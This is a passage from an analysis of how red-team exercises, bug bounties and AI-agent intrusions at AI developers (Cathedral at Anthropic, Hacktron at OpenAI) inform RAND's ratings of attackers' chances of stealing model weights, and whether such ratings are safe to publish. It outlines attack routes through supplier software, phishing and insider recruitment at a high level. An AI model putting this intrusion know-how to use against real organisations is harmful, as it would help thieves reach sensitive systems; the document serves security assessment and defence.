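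The testers' starting position matters even more. Many clients give them an ordinary employee's login on the first day to avoid paying for weeks of phishing. Such a test resembles an OC3 attack, even if one person finishes it in a weekend, because it begins with some of an insider's access. Its success is no evidence that an amateur could have obtained the login.

### Weapons, infrastructure and banks

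The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed tests run on American weapons between 2012 and 2017 in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). Military testers found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development, using fairly simple tools and mostly going unnoticed. A team of two got into one system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and another downloaded 100 gigabytes of data.

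An attack by two people in one day would fit OC1 or OC2 if the testers had started from outside with nothing prepared. Starting access made a difference, since one system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people nearby. GAO also found that many teams could spread through a system once inside, which fits RAND's high scores for expanding illegitimate access (2, 3, 5, 5 and 5 for OC1 to OC5).

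But "nearly all" is the share of systems with a serious weakness, not the success rate of any class of attacker. The tests also varied in their methods and starting points. GAO described them as limited in scope and sophistication, which suggests that stronger attackers would have found more. Some programme officials, however, dismissed results as unrealistic.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA has published detailed accounts of individual exercises. Three of them show how large the gap can be between getting in and reaching the target.

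| Published account | Way in | How far the team got |
|---|---|---|
| *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening of Networks* (2023), on a large infrastructure organisation | Phishing at two sites | Close to two sensitive systems, but extra login checks stopped it at one and time ran out at the other |
| *CISA Red Team's Operations Against a Federal Civilian Executive Branch Organization* (2024) | A known flaw on an unpatched server, and phishing | Full control of one part of the network, then access to another, unnoticed for five months |
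| *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), on another infrastructure organisation | A hidden access tool that an earlier tester had left behind | Control of the main network and several sensitive systems |

The first organisation had mature security but never detected the red team, even when the team tried to provoke a reaction. If the sensitive systems had held weights, the phishing alone would count as a success under RAND's definition, because it brought the team closer to them. A developer that counts only complete thefts would record the same exercise as a failure.

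The second exercise was a long simulation of an attack by a foreign state, and the defenders were not warned. A team that imitates a state can copy its methods but doesn't have its thousand staff or its stock of secret tools, so the team's resources were closer to OC3 than to OC4. The third account reflects poorly on the earlier tester and shows that tests can create the mistakes that RAND lists under misconfiguration.

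All three teams got in, but CISA chose which exercises to publish and had good reason to choose instructive ones, so these results are not a reliable estimate of how often red teams succeed.

European regulators have done the most to standardise such tests. The Bank of England launched its CBEST scheme in 2014, and the European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Specialists first study who is likely to attack a particular bank, and testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now requires important financial firms to run such a test at least every three years, and the active attack must last at least 12 weeks.

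If the testers get stuck, the few managers who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as a login that they failed to steal, so that an early failure doesn't waste the remaining weeks. Leg-ups would also suit RAND's table, because each step gets its own result. However, the regulators publish recurring weaknesses, such as poor password practice, rather than success rates for each step. Outsiders therefore can't use the banks' results, which probably contain the best evidence anywhere on what a small professional team can do in three months.

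### Cathedral and Anthropic

The best-known test of an AI developer is Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, which became public on 26 October 2026. Cathedral says the intrusion took its AI agents under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the startup months earlier. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral had taken part in an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for and report flaws.

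Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, says the agents exploited weaknesses in third-party business software to reach meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral presented this as a warning to every American company that ordinary office software can expose even the most advanced organisations.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed researchers had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems. The access included business contacts at customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said they had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

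The two companies disagree about Cathedral's conduct as well as severity. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. According to a spokesperson cited in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

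凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the opinion of Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, who read the draft at the Post's invitation. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although connections to outside software are hard for everyone to secure.

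Both companies have something to gain from their version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools, has contracts with federal agencies and is valued by investors at $1.4 billion. One of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic needs its customers to trust it. Neither company disputes that a small company got into some business systems through outside software, so that is the safest evidence.

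That case is mainly relevant to two of RAND's rows. Attacks through services and equipment score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for OC1 to OC5, and attacks on suppliers that hold the company's information score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The right row depends on whether the software gave the agents a way into Anthropic's own systems or only held the data, and neither the suppliers nor the flaws are public. If the suppliers didn't know about the flaws, the agents also found zero-days, but a rater shouldn't count the case as three separate successes.

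Cathedral has raised $160 million, far more than an OC3 budget, but RAND classifies operations rather than the organisations behind them. This operation took days, so it most resembles OC2, or a small OC3 operation if several people worked on it. The agents probably supplied labour that a lone professional would not have had in 2024.

The 12-hour figure is less impressive if Anthropic is right about the earlier days of failure. A rater could record a single operation that succeeded in about a week, but recording a failure against Anthropic's own software and a success against its suppliers' software would be more informative, because those attacks belong to different rows.

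It is harder to tell whether the intrusion brought anyone closer to the weights. It could reasonably be called a success on RAND's definition, because salary details and private messages could help a thief deceive or bribe the right engineer. But Cathedral stopped there, so nobody knows how much further a thief would have got. An unnamed US official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind. That is a fair point, but RAND had already given states a 5 for attacks through services and equipment.

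### Other tests of AI developers

Three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, got further into OpenAI in July 2026. They combined two flaws, one in third-party software used for OpenAI's help forum, to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached OpenAI's internal code. This took less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*.

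To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers used an employee's coding assistant to propose a change in OpenAI's main code repository. In a description quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), Hacktron says the accounts could also have led to other services, including email. The description doesn't mention any access to weights.

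Kanchwala reports in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* that the team spent under $3,000 on AI use. Three people worked for three days, and one professional could do those nine days of work in two weeks, so this was an OC2 operation by most measures. RAND gives OC2 a 2 for both attacks through outside code and finding and using zero-days, and one success doesn't contradict either score.

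OpenAI fixed its part of the problem within about 14 hours and paid a reward of $6,500, although the forum was outside the scope of its reward programme. If the researchers had stayed within that scope, they might have found no way in, and OpenAI would have looked more secure than it was. Real attackers ignore such limits, so when a test finds no way in, raters should check what it excluded before they lower a feasibility score.

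US intelligence agencies have also run Anthropic's Mythos model against their own classified systems. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Senator Mark Warner said in June 2026 that the head of the National Security Agency had told him Mythos broke into almost all of them "not in weeks, but in hours". The Next Web (2026) points out that this was a test of the agencies' own defences, and that the Associated Press's account of it relies on one unnamed official.

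This would be startling evidence if the details were public, but a rater can't use it without knowing the number of systems, the model's starting access and what "broke into" means. For example, if the agencies started the model inside a classified network, the result is evidence about expanding illegitimate access, where OC3 to OC5 already score 5, but not about crossing an air gap.

Reward programmes produce a further bias, because researchers announce break-ins but rarely announce that they found nothing. If 40 teams test a company and each has a 5 per cent chance of success, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one gets in, and the public will hear about that one. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a security sprint with outside researchers and raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). Such a sprint would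 be far more useful to raters if OpenAI also published how many teams took part and how long the unsuccessful ones tried.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose a company commissions n independent tests of one attack by one class of attacker, and all of them fail. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If five tests all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 45 per cent. At that rate, all five would fail about one time in 20. If all n tests succeed, the same reasoning gives a lowest plausible rate of 0.05^(1/n).

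| Number of tests | Highest rate if all fail | Lowest rate if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 14 | 19% | 81% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |

A single success proves that a team of that class can carry out the attack, but it doesn't rule out a score of 1, which covers success rates up to 20 per cent. Two successes in two tests would rule it out. Confirming a score of 1 takes 14 failures in a row, and confirming a 5 takes 14 successes in a row. RAND's table has 61 scores of 1, so confirming them all would take 854 tests without a success.

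Mixed results are even less decisive. If three tests out of five succeed, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 to 95 per cent, which overlaps the ranges for all five scores. Estimating a rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 96 tests.

These figures also assume that the tests are independent, but fourteen attempts on one company in one month mostly test the same machines and staff. That may be fine for a company that wants to know its own risk, but checking RAND's scores would require tests at many companies.

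A few tests are still useful if raters combine the results with the experts' opinion. Suppose the experts put a gang's chance of success at 70 per cent, and the raters give that opinion as much weight as ten tests with seven successes. If five new tests all fail, the combined record is seven successes in 15, or 47 per cent, and the score drops from 4 to 3. The raters have to choose how many tests the experts' opinion counts as, but the choice is visible and matters less as results accumulate.

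### Attacks that testers can't try

Testers can't threaten an engineer's family or stage an armed raid, and few employers would let them offer a real bribe. Even a simulated burglary carries legal risk. In 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers inside a county courthouse, although the state's court administration had hired them, and prosecutors took months to drop the charges.

Researchers have tested the milder human methods under controlled conditions. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Bullée and colleagues sent 31 people to 118 employees' offices to ask for the office keys. Of the employees who had not been warned about such tricks, 62.5 per cent handed over their keys, compared with 37 per cent of those who had been warned.

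On RAND's scale, those rates would be a 4 and a 2 for a single request. If each employee decided independently and nobody raised the alarm, an intruder who asked three employees would get at least one key 95 per cent of the time without the warning and 75 per cent with it. The visitors followed a script and needed no special skill, so the result supports high social engineering scores even for weak attackers. But getting an office key is much easier than getting into a guarded data centre, so the result is no reason to raise RAND's score of 1 for amateurs' direct physical access to sensitive systems.

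Red teams also can't match the strongest classes, because they have far fewer people and less time. Five testers working for 12 weeks put in 60 person-weeks. A full OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, and OC5 has ten times as many people for several years. If the testers succeed, a state could presumably do the same, but if they fail, a state's chances remain almost unknown. Red-team results can therefore justify raising the scores for OC4 and OC5 but can rarely justify lowering them.

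Those two classes account for 76 of the 190 ratings. Another 18 ratings cover bribery, extortion, candidate placement, leverage over the company, armed break-in and military takeover by the three weaker classes. So for about half of the ratings, ordinary red-team tests can't produce the run of failed attempts that would justify a low score.

A company can still test parts of these attacks. With its leaders' consent, a tester could apply for a remote job under a false identity to see whether recruiters notice. The company could also have a stranger make some employees an odd but harmless offer, such as a well-paid "consulting" call, and count how many report it. An attacker's chances of recruiting an insider depend heavily on how often employees report such offers. If the attacker approached 50 employees, a reporting rate of 2 per cent would produce about one report, and a rate of 10 per cent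 about five. Staff may resent the deception when they learn of it, and a company that relies on them to report strange offers would have to consider that before running the test.

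## Whether to publish the ratings

RAND's 2024 report is public, so attackers can read it as easily as AI companies can. Most attackers who could steal a frontier model already know most of the 38 methods in the report, so the danger of publishing depends mainly on what they could learn from the 190 feasibility scores.

### Existence, rating, exposure and method

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, are a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard if a capable person could work out the details. Pointing out an especially effective option creates an attention hazard, even if the option is already public. Information that makes an opponent stronger is an enemy hazard,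 which can overlap with the other types.

Anyone who publishes ratings could disclose four different things.

| What becomes public | Example | Main hazard | What RAND published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: a method exists | Machines leak information through radio emissions | Idea | All 38 methods |
| Rating: experts think a class of attacker can use it | OC4 has a 20 to 40 per cent chance | Attention | All 190 scores |
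| Exposure: a named company is open to it | A particular developer's server room has no shielding | Enemy | No ratings of named AI developers |
| Method: how to do it | The equipment and the steps | Data | No instructions, but references to research papers and a few products |

Bostrom's example of an enemy hazard is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the owner will return. A published list of one developer's weaknesses would help a thief in much the same way. RAND's scores, however, describe a hypothetical average company, so a thief still has to find out whether the real target is vulnerable.

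Bostrom doesn't try to weigh these hazards against the benefits of openness. His typology helps sort the arguments about RAND's table but can't settle them.

### What a thief could learn from the scores

An attacker has to search through many possible ways of doing harm, and Bostrom points out that defenders can shorten the search by discussing their worst weaknesses. RAND's own scores give a rough upper limit on this help. Suppose a thief knows all 38 methods, has no idea which ones work and can try only one. Using the middle of each probability band, the chances of success are:

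| Class | Any method at random | Any method scoring above 1 | A method with the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 17% | 36% | 50% |
| OC2 | 22% | 39% | 70% |
| OC3 | 43% | 53% | 90% |
| OC4 | 59% | 60% | 90% |
| OC5 | 75% | 75% | 90% |

Lone professionals (OC2) and gangs (OC3) would gain the most from the full table, and the strongest states (OC5) the least. But professionals don't choose their methods at random. Criminals already use OC2's two best methods, tricking employees and attacking outdated machines, all the time, so OC2 attackers would gain almost nothing from seeing the ratings for those methods.

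A less obvious score might change a weaker attacker's plans. A gang that had considered only software attacks might notice its score of 4 for bribery, although the criminals who bribed Coinbase's support workers evidently thought of it themselves. The low scores could also save a gang from wasting time on nine methods that would probably fail.

Even an attacker who knows every method can learn from the ratings what defenders believe. A state with an unusually good side-channel attack could see that RAND's experts gave OC5 only a 3 for side channels and that shielding begins at the fourth security level, and reasonably conclude that many companies have no defence against its attack. This is the best reason to worry about what strong attackers might learn, but hiding the scores wouldn't help much, because RAND's public list of protections reveals nearly the same thing. A state that can run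 an OC5 operation could probably steal a confidential copy of the table anyway.

### What defenders gain

RAND warns that without a common reference, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. That is a good reason to publish the attacker classes and security levels, but a weaker reason to publish every score. The SL5 Task Force, for example, wrote its draft standard without ranking threats by feasibility. Officials could also read the scores in confidence. But insurers, suppliers, legislators and new AI developers may also want to check a company's claims, and nobody can list all these readers in advance.

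Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Anyone can count the rows and see that RAND's figure of eight methods open only to states should be nine. Researchers can compare the scores for protected hardware with the cheap attacks published in 2025. But the mistakes they find may not be corrected. RAND revised the report in June 2024 to add acknowledgements, correct the formatting and extend an appendix, but the count is still wrong.

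A complete table is also more useful to a defender than to a thief, because a company has to consider all 38 methods, while a thief needs only one that works and may already have one in mind. The ten methods open to amateurs mostly exploit carelessness, so a company that reads about them can often respond with simple steps, such as installing updates or searching for stray copies.

These benefits seem to outweigh the small amount of help that RAND's table gives to thieves. The balance changes when ratings become more specific.

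### When detail becomes dangerous

A thief could use a published rating of a named developer to decide where to start, and the reasons behind the rating would help even more. If an evaluator scores an attack's difficulty in points, and most of the points are for the inside information it requires, a thief knows to look for an employee who might share that information. But critics need the same breakdown to check the rating.

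Publications that look harmless on their own can also, when combined, help an attacker guess a developer's weaknesses. Suppose a newspaper reports that a named developer has reached the third security level but not the fourth. Anyone can look up what RAND adds at the fourth level, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, and guess what the developer lacks. The guess may be wrong, because a company can have some protections from a higher level without meeting all its requirements. The attackers best able to exploit those gaps are states, which have other ways to investigate a target.

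Hiding information selectively can backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Peter Wright's "rather dull" book *Spycatcher* became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If RAND had removed only the row on side channels from its table, readers would have wondered what was special about side channels. It is safer to decide in advance which kinds of information to withhold, such as instructions and the weaknesses of named companies, and to apply that rule to every attack method.

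### The missing scores of 2026

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated 44 methods for the same five attacker classes in their study of AI know-how, producing 220 scores. They refer readers to Appendix D for the full results, but that appendix covers compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. The report's list of tables includes no table of scores either. The report gives no reason for this.

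The report names several methods that the experts considered feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting misconfigurations and former employees. Those results are probably the most useful ones to a weak attacker, so leaving out the table withholds little that would help such attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking the scores. The researchers promised the experts anonymity, but a table of combined scores needn't reveal who gave which answer.

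The list of tables doesn't include the study's "gap scores" either. The case for keeping those confidential is stronger, because they could show where a security level is too weak.

### Smartcards and software flaws

Smartcard evaluators publish their scoring method but restrict access to details of the attacks. ENISA's public rules contain the full points table and an outline of each type of attack. They refer readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions and example ratings. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which established the certification scheme, has a separate article on protecting information.

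The arrangement makes sense for smartcards, because detailed instructions can let a less skilled person repeat an expert's attack. In the earlier example of a hardware security module, publishing the method cut the attack's difficulty from 28 points to 15. A RAND score can't have that effect, since a thief who learns that an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success still doesn't know how to carry it out.

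Not all chip certifiers keep this kind of information secret. PSA Certified published its *Attack Methods* in December 2025, and readers may share it without restriction.

Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the product's maker first and publish the details later. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. In July 2025 it also began a trial in which it announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw in a particular product, without explaining how the flaw works.

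Delaying publication works well when someone can remove the danger before the delay ends. The researchers who extracted one layer of OpenAI's models warned the affected developers, who could then change their systems. Ninety days is too short for any company to fix its employees' willingness to take a bribe, so a short delay would do little to make most of RAND's scores safer to publish.

### The bird-flu papers

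The best-documented dispute over publishing dangerous research began in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each created a virus based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread among people. H5N1 rarely infected humans but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

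Fouchier submitted a paper to Science and Kawaoka submitted one to Nature. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that both journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference in Malta that September, so the board could try to keep the method secret but not the fact that such a virus was possible.

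In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, voting to support publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. It judged that the revised papers didn't appear to enable immediate misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

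Officials had looked for a way to give the full papers only to people who needed them. Export-control and freedom-of-information laws made this difficult, and no workable system was ready in time. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending the revised paper to Science.

The outcome gives some support to publishing RAND's table, which contains far less practical detail than either paper. But the flu papers also had a different potential benefit, since better monitoring of flu could save many lives. A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper after seeing the same evidence as the majority. If specialists disagree that much about specific papers, a developer shouldn't expect them to agree on how dangerous a table of ratings is.

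### Coarser scores, delay and private sharing

RAND could have published less by naming, for each method, only the weakest attacker class that scores above 1. Companies could still have used this to decide where protections should begin. A lone professional choosing at random from the feasible methods would have had a 39 per cent chance of success, compared with 70 per cent for one who could see the top scores. But readers couldn't have distinguished a method that barely passes the 20 per cent threshold from one that nearly always works.

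A publisher can also release the scores but restrict the reasoning. RAND already does this to some extent, since its list includes a few state methods only because several experts testified about cases that aren't public. Outsiders who disagree with such a judgement can't identify where it went wrong. Independent reviewers with access to the evidence could partly make up for this. RAND's 2024 report had two peer reviewers, one from another research organisation, and a future study could let its reviewers read the experts' individual answers.

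Delaying publication also reduces scrutiny, because critics see the scores only after companies may have acted on them. If RAND had waited two years to publish its 2024 table, AI models would have made the amateurs' score of 1 for zero-days look too low by the time it came out. The scores would have been less useful to both thieves and defenders. A delay is better suited to a weakness in one product or company that someone is already fixing.

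AI developers could instead share detailed ratings among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious place, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have already sought comments on their draft from people attending it. Developers could then discuss weaknesses that none of them would put in a public report. But higher scores can lead to more expensive protections, so every member would have a reason to prefer low ones, and no outsider could object.

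Including people from outside the industry would help. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, the expert group that works on smartcard attack ratings includes certification bodies, test laboratories and users as well as developers. QARC's *Side-Channel Vulnerabilities and Countermeasures in PQC Implementations* describes a talk that university researchers gave to more than 60 of the group's experts.

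A larger group scrutinises the ratings better but is more likely to leak them. If each of 60 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 45 per cent. A group of ten would have a 10 per cent chance, but it might not include anyone who knows how spies recruit employees or how to attack a chip. Developers that share the document privately should therefore assume that it will eventually leak, and leave out any instructions that a thief could follow.
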